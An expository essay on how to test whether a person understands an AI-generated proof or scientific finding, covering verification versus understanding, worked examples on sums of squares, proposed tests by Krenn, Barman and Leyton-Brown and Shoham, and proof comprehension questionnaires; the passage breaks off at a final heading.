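# Testing whether a person understands a scientific or engineering result produced by AI

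## Correct, known and understood: what a test has to separate

A test of understanding is a task whose outcome is evidence that a person grasps why something is true. Such tests now have a use beyond teaching, because AI systems produce proofs, engineering designs and scientific findings that people can check before anyone can explain them. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, in 372 families, in one public repository. Many of the results OpenAI released that month came with a formal proof, written in the proof language Lean, so that a computer program can check every step. A mathematician can be sure that such a theorem is true, and build on it, without understanding why it is true.

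*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on tacit knowledge and AI-generated science, says that when human reading was the only way to confirm a proof, understanding came as a by-product of checking. But Avigad (2026) remarks in *Mathematical Understanding* that mathematicians quite often feel they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it. A checker like Lean can now confirm a proof without anyone reading it line by line.

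Whether a theorem is correct, whether a person knows that it is correct, and whether that person understands why it holds are therefore separate questions. The theorem's correctness doesn't depend on who has read it. A person can know that it is correct by hearing that a trustworthy checker has accepted the proof, without understanding why it holds. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) bases a proposal for the scientific record on this distinction. It calls a finding "verified" once it has passed the checks its field accepts, and "understood" only when members of the scientific community can also explain, defend and contest it.

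A result is always verified by a particular method, and that method can miss mistakes. A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to check whether the statement is the one the author meant. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) points out that, outside mathematics, a calculation and its test can agree because both contain the same mistaken assumption. A person who can see what the method left out already knows more than someone who knows only that the result passed.

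Knowledge is easier to pass from one person to another than understanding, and this is part of what separates them. If someone at the station tells you that the next train arrives at 4:15, you now know it too. A teacher who explains how type II diabetes works cannot be as sure that the class will understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), which gives both examples, also includes a counterexample from those who disagree. If you ask a colleague why she is late and she says "traffic", you seem to understand her lateness straight away. The usual reply is that you already knew how traffic delays people. This background knowledge seems to be the crux for AI-produced results, because readers of a new proof often lack it. Heidari and Mohseni treat a successful formal check as something like a trusted witness's word, from which people learn that the result holds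 but not why. They extend the point to a human who checks every line.

A question that a person can answer just by having been told the answer, such as "Is the theorem true?", cannot detect understanding. Most proposals instead test what the person can do, in keeping with the ability account, the philosophical view that understanding consists in being able to do certain things.

### The result, the argument and the machine

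Before choosing a task, a tester has to decide what the person is supposed to understand. There are at least three candidates: the result, the argument for it, and the AI system that produced both. People discussing AI easily shift from one to another.

For a driver checking the fuel level, the gauge is what the philosopher John Greco calls a vehicle, but a mechanic can make the gauge itself an object of study. AI systems and their outputs can also be either vehicles or objects of study. A number theorist may follow a proof written by a language model without knowing anything about the model, while an engineer who knows in detail how the model works may be unable to follow the proof. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how far humans can make sense of machine reasoning, makes the same distinction. It holds that practical access to a result need not bring conceptual access to the intelligence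 that produced it.

Understanding a result is also different from understanding the argument for it. Many people use a theorem well, knowing what it covers and what follows from it, without having seen a proof. People sometimes understand only part of an argument. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map, using a computer to check more cases than a human could survey. Nobody grasped the argument case by case, but humans had designed the overall strategy and could understand the program. Heidari and Mohseni say this is part of why the proof was eventually accepted. An AI-generated proof may have no strategy that any human understands, and it may be unreadable in practice. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* cites a solution to one Olympiad problem by AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry, that runs to more than a hundred steps, many of which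 its developers called "extremely tedious to a human reader".

### A theorem with two proofs

Avigad's chapter gives an example from the Greek mathematician Diophantus, who noticed that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, in two ways: 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Whenever two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product.

One proof multiplies everything out, then subtracts and adds the same quantity, 2abcd:

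(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)

= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

With a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, the last line gives 4² + 7². Changing d to −2 gives 8² + (−1)², the other way of writing 65 as a sum of two squares. School algebra is enough to check every step, but Avigad complains that the proof leaves it mysterious why those particular terms regroup so neatly.

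The other proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. In this system −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and arithmetic cannot tell them apart. Swap i for −i everywhere in a correct calculation and it stays correct. The swap turns α = a + bi into its conjugate, α* = a − bi, and because the swap respects multiplication, (αβ)* = α*β*. Now define the norm of α as α times its conjugate:

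N(α) = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b²

Norms are exactly the sums of two squares. And they multiply:

N(αβ) = αβ·α*β* = αα*·ββ* = N(α)N(β)

So if x and y are both norms, so is xy, which is the theorem. For 65, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) is 4 + 7i, and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) is 8 − i.

A proof checker would accept either proof, and a reader of either one knows the theorem is true. Avigad reports that the norm proof typically produces an "aha" moment, even in experts. Psychologists would call this feeling felt understanding, and it can mislead, so a tester needs other evidence.

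### Six candidate criteria

**Explanation** means saying in one's own words why the result holds, with a marker scoring the account. A good answer here is that sums of two squares are norms and that norms multiply. But a person can repeat that answer after reading it once, and a person with an AI system at hand doesn't even need to read it. The criterion can also fail people who do understand, since some philosophers hold that people can understand things they cannot put into words.

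**What-if questions** ask how a result or system would differ if some condition changed. Answering them is also called counterfactual prediction. They suit both engineering and mathematics. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) gives the example of asking how a measuring machine's accuracy would change if its red laser were replaced with a blue one, which has a shorter wavelength. However, a person may remember the answer or reach it without using the explanation being tested.

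**Forward prediction** is saying what a given model will output for a given input before seeing the output. It is aimed at the system more than at any argument. As a small example, the last line of the expansion proof can be treated as a machine that takes in four numbers and returns two. Someone who has memorised the formula will correctly predict that 3, 1, 4, 1 yields 11 and 7 (10 × 17 = 170 = 11² + 7²), but may have no idea why the machine works.

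**Unaided reproduction** means rebuilding the reasoning without the AI system or its text. Heidari and Mohseni want the research community to keep the ability to do this for machine-made proofs. The expansion proof is three lines long, so someone can reproduce it from memory without understanding it, and the written proof would look the same either way. With a two-hundred-page proof, the test is probably wrong in the opposite direction, because someone who understands the main idea well may still fail to recover the details.

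**Transfer** is using the idea on a problem that the original explanation did not include. For example, an examiner could ask for a proof that the product of two numbers of the form a² − 2b² also has that form. The problem involves no complex numbers, but a reader who understood the norm proof can adapt it by swapping √2 for −√2 where the original swapped i for −i. A transfer test may not show where the ability came from. A trained algebraist would solve this problem without having seen the two-squares theorem, and a beginner who followed the proof might fail for lack of practice with square roots.

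**Fault detection** is finding an error, planted or real, in a result or its explanation. Suppose the tester changes one sign, so that the formula ends in (ad − bc)². A reader who tries 5 × 13 gets 4² + 1² = 17 instead of 65 and knows something is wrong, which takes diligence but very little insight. A reader who understands the idea may still skim past the sign. Errors in the idea itself make better tests, such as an argument that relies on the unstated assumption that triples of numbers multiply the way Gaussian integers do.

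### Changing the theorem

That last error leads to the what-if questions, where the two proofs differ most in what a reader learns from them. Two changes to the theorem show this difference.

A test could replace a² + b² with a² + 2b² and ask whether the product of two numbers of that form also has that form. A reader who has only checked the expansion knows that a regrouping trick worked for a² + b², but has little basis for predicting the answer. The obvious adaptation is to leave the brackets unchanged and put a 2 in front of the last one, giving (ac − bd)² + 2(ad + bc)². For 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², this gives 36, but the product is 33. The reader might then reasonably conclude that the property doesn't hold for a² + 2b².

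The number 33 does have the form a² + 2b², since it equals 1² + 2·4². A reader of the norm proof can predict this. When √−2 replaces i, the norm of a + b√−2 is (a + b√−2)(a − b√−2) = a² + 2b². Swapping the two square roots works as before, so these norms multiply as well. The method also produces the 1 and the 4, since (1 + √−2)(3 + √−2) = 1 + 4√−2, and it shows that the bracket the naive attempt got wrong should be (ac − 2bd)². Once they have the corrected formula, anyone can verify it by multiplying out.

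The philosopher Mark Steiner treated something like this as the mark of an explanatory proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, he held that varying the central feature of such a proof yields a series of related theorems, each with its own adapted proof. *AI to Learn 2.0* has a more modest version for learners who meet a machine-checked proof, in which they find where a hypothesis enters the argument and then adapt that step when the hypothesis changes.

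The property fails for sums of three squares. Alaca and Williams, in *Nonexistence of a Composition Law*, give the example 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 0² + 1² + 2², whose product, 15, is not a sum of three squares. *Sums of more than two squares* explains why in two lines. A square leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 8. Three such remainders can add up to anything from 0 to 6 modulo 8, but never to 7, which is the remainder 15 leaves.

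The reader who only checked the algebra is again badly placed, perhaps worse than before. Nothing in the expansion proof hints that three squares should behave differently from two, and Euler found a similar identity for four squares. The reader who knows the norm proof is only somewhat better off. That reader can say that the property would hold if there were a way of multiplying triples of numbers under which the sum of squares behaves like a norm, but the norm proof doesn't show whether such a multiplication exists. Adolf Hurwitz settled that question in 1898 by proving that identities of this kind, in which each new term is linear in each of the two original sets of numbers, exist only for 1, 2, 4 or 8 squares. Conrad's *The Hurwitz Theorem on Sums of Squares* connects each case to a number system: the real numbers, the complex numbers, and two larger systems called the quaternions and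 the octonions. There is no such system for three squares. A reader who understood the norm idea but didn't know Hurwitz's theorem could easily make the reasonable but wrong guess that some three-part number system gives an identity for three squares.

Hurwitz's theorem does not settle every question of this type. Every odd positive number can be written as x² + 2y² + 4z², and the product of two odd numbers is odd, so the property holds trivially among odd numbers. Yet Alaca and Williams prove that it does not come from an identity. Somebody who reasons that the property must fail when there is no identity would be right about three squares but wrong about this form.

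So a yes or no alone is weak evidence that a person understands the argument. Someone with no interest in norms can multiply small examples and find 15 almost at once. A tester who wants to know whether the person understands the argument has to ask for the reason too, which makes the what-if question partly a test of explanation.

The philosophers Marc Lange and Atoosa Kasirzadeh both deny that the capacity to answer what-if questions goes along with explanatory power in mathematics. Kasirzadeh doubts that one can meaningfully vary the facts that do the explaining, since mathematical truths could not have been otherwise. The two-squares questions avoid this second problem. The tester changes the statement, so nobody has to imagine that 5 × 13 is something other than 65, and both answers are ordinary theorems. But the questions don't answer the objection that the capacity and explanatory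 power don't go together, and the reader who stumbles on 15 is a fair illustration of that objection.

### What a score can and cannot carry

Suppose a tester writes ten yes-or-no questions like the two above, each naming a new family of numbers and asking whether products stay inside it. Someone who guesses will average five out of ten, and scores are meaningful only in comparison with this chance level. A guesser gets six or more about 38% of the time, so a six is weak evidence that someone did more than guess. A guesser gets nine or more only about 1% of the time. With four options per question, the chance level falls to two and a half. Luck matters more on a short test. On the two questions above, a guesser gets both right one time in four.

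Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same score when nothing relevant has changed. If a reader scores nine on Monday and four on Thursday, on matched questions and with no study in between, the scores are mostly noise. Disagreement between markers adds more noise when the answers are written explanations, because the same answer might get eight points from one marker and three from another.

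A perfectly reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Anyone with a calculator will score ten out of ten every time on ten multiplications like 10 × 17, but the score doesn't measure whether they understand norms. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure rather than something else, such as memory or general skill. One rough check is to give the same questions to similar people who have never seen the proof. If they average eight and the people who studied it also average eight, the questions are measuring algebra that both groups already knew.

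Another check is to give the same people a pre-test before the explanation and a post-test of different but matched questions after it, and to take the difference in scores as what they learned. This works only if the test is neither too hard nor too easy for them. Beginners who get ten questions far beyond them will score at the bottom both times, even if the explanation taught them something. This is called a floor effect. On a yes-or-no test the floor is the chance level, about five out of ten, which is easy to mistake for partial knowledge. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top. Experts who average 9.5 on the pre-test can gain half a point at most, while a group that starts at five can gain five. A tester who compares the two gains could decide that the explanation did nothing for the experts, when their scores had almost no room to rise.

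## Two proposed tests of scientific understanding

Using a test score to measure understanding requires an assumption about how understanding is connected to what a person can do. The ability account provides one, though philosophers who hold this view disagree about which abilities matter. Two groups of researchers have proposed tests based on the version developed by the philosopher of science Henk de Regt.

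### Which abilities

De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, asked what makes a theory intelligible to the scientists who use it. In de Regt's later wording, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation. Someone who pictures a gas as a crowd of small particles can tell, without calculating the amount, that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often. The context matters because scientists' skills differ, so a theory that one community finds intelligible may be opaque to another.

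The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. Scientists who can't anticipate consequences this way might still find the theory intelligible in some other way, so a test built on the criterion gives firmer evidence when people pass than when they fail. De Regt defines a phenomenon as understood if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory and contradicts neither itself nor the evidence. This definition doesn't refer to any particular person, so a tester has more to specify.

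Alison Hills is more specific about the person. In "Understanding Why" (2016) she supposes that q is the reason why p, and lists six things that someone who understands why p can do in the right circumstances:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in their own words;
3. infer p from q;
4. infer a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′;
5. given p, identify q as the reason;
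6. given p′, identify q′ as the reason.

Let p be the theorem about sums of two squares and q the fact that norms multiply. Then p′ could be the corresponding theorem about numbers of the form a² + 2b², with √−2 in place of i. A person with a good memory could show most of the abilities that concern only p, so a tester learns more from the abilities that involve p′, which the original explanation didn't contain.

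Avigad argues from the way people talk that understanding mathematics consists of having certain abilities. A teacher asked what it means that a student understands complex analysis will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. A group is a set whose members combine according to a few fixed rules, like the rotations of a square, and a person can recite the definition without understanding the concept. Understanding it also involves coming up with examples, telling different kinds of group apart and using theorems about them. Avigad accepts that these abilities are vague and open-ended as a set, since ordinary talk about concepts is too. A tester, however, must choose which abilities to test before anyone sits the test.

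Avigad's bundle of abilities includes justifying each step of a proof and discovering that proof and others like it. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré's observation that nearly all readers want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. Why the steps come in that order would be a good question to ask about an AI-generated proof, and checking the proof line by line does not help answer it.

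### A teacher, a student and a referee

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. Scientists would use it constantly, but they would also want to understand how the predictions come about. Krenn and colleagues use de Regt and Dieks's criterion to define this missing understanding because a tester can apply the criterion to what scientists achieve, without inspecting their methods.

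A program that found the best material yet for storing energy might revolutionise batteries, but on this view it would add no understanding unless chemists could apply the underlying principles elsewhere without a full computation. Krenn and colleagues contrast this with real cases, including a computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure. The search found stable alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ rather than a dense phase of NH₃. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a common process in acid-base chemistry, and it has since become a general principle about matter at high pressure that chemists can use without simulation.

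Krenn and colleagues propose a test of whether an AI system has scientific understanding. A teacher, either human or AI, explains a scientific theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student. A human referee then tests the teacher and the student independently. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, on non-trivial points and in various contexts, Krenn and colleagues conclude that the teacher has scientific understanding. They reason that scientists already recognise understanding in one another by letting the other person pass it on.

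The student matters more than the teacher in testing whether a person understands an AI's result. A match shows that the student understands the result as well as the teacher does, so the strength of that evidence depends on how well the teacher understands it.

Barman, Caron, de Regt and a fourth author criticise the test on three grounds in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024). It equates understanding with teaching ability, but a teacher who understands the subject may fail to teach it to a bad learner. A teacher and student who are equally wrong could give indistinguishable explanations, and the teacher would pass. The test is also vague about which contexts to use and what makes one explanation better than another, so the verdict may depend on the referee.

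The complaint about bad learners seems the weakest of the three. Krenn and colleagues offer successful transfer as a sufficient condition for understanding, so a teacher who fails with a slow student may still understand, and they concede in a footnote that the test will leave some cases undecided. Shared error is more serious, because they explicitly leave aside whether the teacher's explanation is true, and a student who absorbs a fluent but mistaken explanation from an AI system will match the system very well. A knowledgeable referee would notice the mistake, but the test would then depend on the referee's own knowledge, which nobody may yet have for a new AI-generated proof.

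### A test paper about a spring

Barman and colleagues propose scoring understanding instead of relying on a referee's impression. Their Scientific Understanding Benchmark would collect sets of questions written by experts in many fields, with each set measuring how well a person or machine understands some phenomenon. They break understanding down into three conditions. The person must have a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon, which what-questions measure. The person must also be able to produce explanations that are consistent and fit the evidence, which why-questions measure. Finally, the person must correctly answer what-if questions about a broad range of changes.

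Their example for the what-if questions is a mass on a spring. In the usual idealised model, the mass takes a time T to go back and forth once:

T = 2π√(m/k)

Here m is the mass and k, the spring constant, is the force needed per unit of stretch. Barman and colleagues ask what would happen to the period if the spring constant changed, which tests whether a person can use the model. With a spring four times as stiff, the period halves. They also ask what would happen if the spring broke, which tests whether the person knows when the model no longer applies. The mass would stop oscillating and the formula would no longer apply, since setting k = 0 would mean dividing by zero.

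A tester could write the rest of the test in the same way. A what-question might ask what k measures. Barman and colleagues distinguish at least three kinds of why-question. One kind concerns a single fact, such as why the mass returns. A contrastive question might ask why a heavy mass takes longer to complete a swing than a light one on the same spring, and the answer is that the same force accelerates it less. A resemblance question might ask why wide and narrow swings take equally long, which a person could know the formula by heart and still be unable to answer. The answer is that pulling the mass twice as far doubles the force on it, so it covers twice the distance in the same time.

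The score depends on how many answers are correct, and some questions count more than others. Barman and colleagues leave the weights and any pass mark to whoever runs the test, because they think understanding comes in degrees. They recommend varied formats and levels of difficulty, unambiguous wording, repeated testing, and questions whose answers are hard to find online.

Barman and colleagues also expect anyone who can answer what-if questions to be able to answer why-questions, though not the reverse. This looks too optimistic. A person can replace k with 4k in the formula and report that the period halves without knowing why, just as someone can find that the two-squares property fails for three squares by multiplying small examples. De Regt's phrase "without performing exact calculations" would have excluded such answers, but Barman and colleagues left it out when they restated his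 criterion as the ability to draw counterfactual inferences. A tester could restore this condition by taking away the calculator and the formula sheet and asking only whether the mass would speed up or slow down. Someone guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the test would need more of them.

The benchmark is also hard to apply to an AI result because experts may not yet know the answers to the interesting what-if questions about a new proof, as physicists do for springs. Barman and colleagues foresee this problem when they discuss machines, and suggest that a field could list what-if questions with unknown answers and mark the responses once researchers have settled them. That could take years. In the meantime, a tester can use questions whose answers a computer can check directly, as with small sums of squares, or have an AI system write the questions and mark the responses,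 and accept that its mistakes will end up in the marking scheme.

Barman and colleagues use a written test to rework the experiment with the teacher and the student. The student takes a pre-test, interacts with the teacher and takes a post-test, and the rise in the score indicates how well the teacher conveyed the subject. The teacher takes a separate test of their own understanding. If the teacher and student are equally wrong, both now score badly. If the teacher understands the subject but can't teach it, the teacher scores well but the student's score doesn't rise. The tester still can't tell from a single pair whether the teacher explained badly or the student learned slowly, so they would need several students for each teacher.

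### How long the paper would have to be

In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) show how to calculate the number of questions a test needs. They define a subject as a pool of questions, each with a probability of being drawn, and a rule that scores answers from 0 to 1. They count a person or machine as understanding the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and it hardly ever gives a ridiculous answer, meaning one that scores 0. Ordinary mistakes are acceptable, and "I don't know" can earn a high score when it is the right response. A reader of the norm proof who says they don't know whether a suitable three-part number system exists should score higher than one who is sure it does.

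The condition about ridiculous answers is what makes the test long. Suppose a person would answer 1% of the pool absurdly. The probability of getting through n randomly drawn questions without an absurd answer is 0.99ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs that probability to be no higher than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the person has to answer 299 questions without a single absurd answer. At two minutes each, that takes about ten hours, all on one theorem or one chip design. If the person slips once, the number needed rises to 473. Shorter tests rule out much less:

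| Questions answered, none absurdly | Rate of absurd answers that the test can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% or more |
| 100 | 3% or more |
| 1,000 | 0.3% or more |
| 10,000 | 0.03% or more |

Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest a much stricter limit of about 0.05%. Someone who gives absurd answers at that rate has about a 95% chance of getting through a 100-question exam without one. A thousand answers with no absurd ones are too few to show that a person meets this limit. Ten thousand are enough, but Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that no school test could be that long. Estimating an average score takes fewer questions. If someone averages 0.9 on 100 random questions, the tester can be 95% confident that their average over the whole pool is above 0.81.

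A tester can ask fewer questions if the person explains their answers. When the person states a definite procedure, the tester can give credit for every question in the pool that the procedure would answer correctly. For example, the explanation "Numbers of the form a² + rb² are the norms of a + b√−r, and norms multiply" answers the question for r = 2, r = 3 and every larger whole number. If a correct procedure covers half the pool, any absurd answers must come from the other half. The tester then only has to rule out a 2% rate in that half, which takes 149 answers with no absurd ones among them. If the procedure covers nine-tenths of the pool, 29 such answers are enough.

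The shorter test assumes that the person really used the stated procedure and would apply it reliably every time. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call the second assumption the more optimistic, and people do make slips in procedures they know well. The explanation also has to give an actual procedure, such as an equation or code, and not just a convincing paragraph. 29 questions and an explanation would still fit into an afternoon, but someone has to judge whether the explanation is correct. Barman and colleagues wanted the referee not to have to make that judgment.

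The calculation also requires the questions to be drawn at random from the pool. An experienced examiner who picks the dozen most revealing questions may well learn more than from the same number chosen at random, but can't put a confidence level on the result.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

People can pass a test of abilities, like any other exam, by memorising answers. To prevent this, Barman and colleagues recommend asking many different why-questions, for instance by changing "why A rather than B?" to "why A rather than C?". Leyton-Brown and Shoham would include natural rephrasings of each question in the pool. A week-old AI result has no textbook to memorise, but a candidate could ask the AI system for the fifty most likely questions and learn the answers. Memorising stops working when the pool is much bigger than anyone could learn. Families of number forms provide such a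 pool, but many single results probably don't. For those, the tester may have to rely on one or two surprising questions.

A tidy but false explanation is harder to catch. A review of de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a just-so story, invented to fit the known facts, could apparently satisfy his definition. De Regt doesn't simply require truth because scientists can also understand things through idealised models, such as the spring formula, which ignores friction and the spring's own mass. *Scientific understanding* (de Regt, 2015) argues that the crucial condition is intelligibility, which allows for such models. What-if questions can separate a useful idealisation from a just-so story if somebody can check the answers independently and the tester happens to ask about a case where the story is wrong.

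The opposite worry is that a person might understand something but lack the skill to express it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham reply that someone who can't solve any addition problem doesn't understand arithmetic. Their reply covers total failure, but not an engineer who always knows which part of a design will break and can't say why. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* cites a four-year study of ecologists in which skills that partly make up scientific understanding often developed before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit. Such people would lose marks on a test consisting only of written explanations. What-if questions help because the engineer can answer them by pointing at the part. If someone fails in every format, including pointing, there is very little reason left to think they understand.

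Other philosophers think that understanding is something beyond performance. Stuart describes John Bengson's view that practical understanding is an intellectual grasp of a method, including how each step leads to the next, and that skilful activity expresses this grasp. Stuart answers with Michael Strevens's proposal that grasping a property is simply being very good at tasks related to it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham appeal to the pragmatist principle that two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept. Avigad talks about abilities, but he places his view closer to theories of mental representations than to behaviourism, as long as those theories include the processes that act on the representations.

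This dispute would matter to a tester if two people could do equally well on every possible question while one of them still lacked the grasp. No real test comes close to asking every possible question. A critic who suspects that someone lacks the grasp after 299 good answers can always say that the 300th question would have revealed the lack, which is an objection to the length of the test.

Stuart has a different objection that does affect the design. He thinks understanding requires skills, which people learn, control and deserve credit for, and not just abilities. A radiologist who has learned to find tumours in X-rays understands more as a result, but someone with 20/20 vision doesn't understand more than someone with 20/30 vision just because they see more detail. A single score can't show whether a person learned an ability or always had it, so a tester who accepts this view also needs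 a pre-test.

### When the candidate brings an AI

Barman and colleagues apply their framework to humans, machine learning models and "model-augmented humans", people working together with a model. They also allow candidates to retrieve information from databases or the internet. A person who passes every question to a capable AI system and copies out the replies would therefore get the same score as the system. It is hard to object to this on a strict ability account. Avigad sets aside whether a student, a neural network or a whole community of mathematicians implements an ability, and a person using an AI system could be added to his list.

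One reply is that the score is accurate but measures the person and the AI system together. If a company only needs somebody to be able to answer questions about a design, it may be right to test the two together. To find out whether the person understands the design, the tester has to remove the AI system and ask again. In Krenn's version the referee already tests the student independently of the teacher. The tester can still allow pencil and paper, since a physicist who needs them can still understand physics, and they don't supply the answers. A score that falls back to its pre-test level without the AI system suggests that the person had access to good answers but had learned very little. Stuart's view also favours testing the person alone, because he thinks AI increases people's understanding when they use it to build skills of their own.

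### Whether anyone has run the benchmark

The 2024 paper on the Scientific Understanding Benchmark gives a plan and sample questions but not a finished test, and no published study seems to have used the benchmark on people. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces WhatIfBench, a large set of what-if questions for evaluating AI models. Its questions come from public websites such as xkcd's What If and Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, so a person taking the test could look up the discussions.

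DiscoveryWorld, described in Ai2's *Evaluating scientific discovery agents*, comes closer. It sets tasks in fictional scientific settings so that prior knowledge won't help. In one task, the player has to find the cause of an outbreak of illness, and in another, the equation that governs a quantum reactor. The scoring covers whether the player solved the task and whether they understood the discovery. Practising scientists have made all of the discoveries, but they worked out the answers themselves, which a person reading an AI's finished result doesn't do.

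Parts of the plan exist elsewhere. Researchers have given chess grandmasters a pre-test and a post-test on ideas taken from the program AlphaZero, and mathematics educators have written comprehension tests for individual proofs.

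## Comprehension tests for readers of a proof

The proof tests respond to Poincaré's complaint that checking every step of a proof doesn't tell readers why the steps come in that order. Building on this complaint, Hamami and Morris (2023) argue in *Understanding in Mathematics* that understanding a proof means being able to reconstruct the plan behind it.

### The plan behind a proof

A plan, in the paper's sense, starts with the intention to prove the theorem and splits it into smaller intentions until each one is a single inference. The paper's toy example is the claim that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The plan splits this into three tasks: show it for even n, show it for odd n, and draw the conclusion. The even case splits again, into writing n as 2k and rearranging n² + 3n as 2(2k² + 3k). The plan forms a tree with the theorem at the top. A reader has to recover the tree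 and be able to work out each split themselves, given only the goal above it. That is easy here, because trying even and odd numbers separately is a standard method.

It is much harder in their main example, James McKay's 1959 proof of a theorem about finite groups. Suppose a group has n members and a prime p divides n. The theorem is that the number of members x with xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p, where 1 stands for the member that changes nothing. McKay considers every list of p members whose product is 1. There are nᵖ⁻¹ such lists, because you can choose all the members but the last freely, and only one choice of the last then works. If you move the first member of a list to the end, the product is still 1. A list that repeats a single member stays the same when you do this, while any other list belongs to a family of p different lists. With r solutions and s families,

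r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹

Since p divides both sp and nᵖ⁻¹, it also divides r.

A reader can check all of this and still have no idea why anyone would think of such lists. In Hamami and Morris's terms, the reader has recovered the tree but can't reproduce its first split. McKay's introduction explains the idea behind the lists through the case p = 2. An equilateral triangle, for example, has six symmetries, which are two rotations, three reflections and doing nothing. The rotations undo each other, and the other four each undo themselves. Members that don't undo themselves always come in pairs, so a group with an even number of members must have an even number that do. McKay's lists extend this pairing from 2 to p.

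A tester can also use the tree to identify where a reader's understanding stops. Hamami and Morris suggest measuring how much a reader understands by the proportion of the tree they have reconstructed, perhaps with extra weight for the difficult splits. They do not specify how much of the tree is enough.

### Seven kinds of question

Educators had already developed a more practical tool. In 2012, Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and four colleagues published a model for assessing proof comprehension, based on earlier tests, the research literature and interviews with mathematicians. The model has seven kinds of question. *Proof comprehension questions* (2021), a University of Edinburgh post about teaching, lists three as local, which concern particular terms or steps, and four as holistic, which concern the whole proof.

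A short proof that there are infinitely many primes shows what the questions look like. It uses the same number N as course notes from Reed College:

1. Take any finite list of primes p₁, p₂, …, pₖ.
2. Let N = p₁p₂…pₖ + 1.
3. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime on the list divides N.
4. Some prime q divides N.
5. So q is not on the list, and no finite list contains every prime.

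In this table of sample questions, the first three rows are local and the other four are holistic.

| Kind of question | Sample question | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | Is 1 a prime? | No. A prime is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. |
| Logical status | Does line 1 assume that the list contains every prime? | No. The argument works for any finite list. |
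| Justification of steps | Why must some prime divide N? | Every whole number above 1 is a prime or a product of primes. |
| Summary | What is the main idea? | From any finite list of primes you can build a number whose prime factors are all missing from the list. |
| Modular structure | Why add 1 in line 2? | So that line 3 can rule out every prime on the list. |
| Transfer | Can the method show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4? | Yes. List some primes of this kind and use N = 4p₁p₂…pₖ − 1. |
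| Illustration by example | What happens if the list is 2 and 7? | N is 15, and the new primes are 3 and 5. |

The transfer question works because multiplying numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 gives a number that also leaves a remainder of 1. The new N leaves a remainder of 3, so at least one of its prime factors must also leave a remainder of 3. Asking about primes that leave a remainder of 1 is trickier. The obvious adaptation is N = 4p₁p₂…pₖ + 1, but if the list contains only 5, this gives 21 = 3 × 7, and both factors leave a remainder of 3. Someone who has learned only to change the formula will probably say that this formula works. There are infinitely many primes of this kind, but proving it takes another idea.

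The seven kinds may not all measure understanding of the proof. Avigad drew up a similar list of eleven abilities in 2008, and Hamami and Morris argue that five of them concern the plan, two belong to checking, and four reflect general skill in mathematics. They count justifying steps to a sceptic as checking, and giving examples as general skill. But giving examples seems to test more than general skill, at least for the primes proof, where a reader who believes that N is always prime will go wrong when N is 15. Still, a careful checker who never understood the plan could answer all three local questions in the table and the one about 2 and 7.

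### Building the tests

In 2017, Mejia-Ramos, Keith Weber and two other colleagues published multiple-choice comprehension tests for three proofs. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, the project began by interviewing a small number of mathematics students with open-ended questions. The researchers used the answers to write a pool of multiple-choice questions, gave the pool to a large sample of students, and dropped the questions that worked badly. Starting with interviews lets test writers use real readers' mistakes as the wrong options.

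All three finished tests had a Cronbach's alpha above 0.7, the level researchers usually accept as reliable. Alpha rises towards 1 as people who do well on some questions also do well on the others. The drawback is that the whole process has to be repeated for every new proof. *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof* (Bickerton and Sangwin, 2020) describes a method that takes less work, which is to break a proof into parts and use a checklist to write questions that a computer can mark. Its results from using such questions are only preliminary.

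### Training people to read proofs

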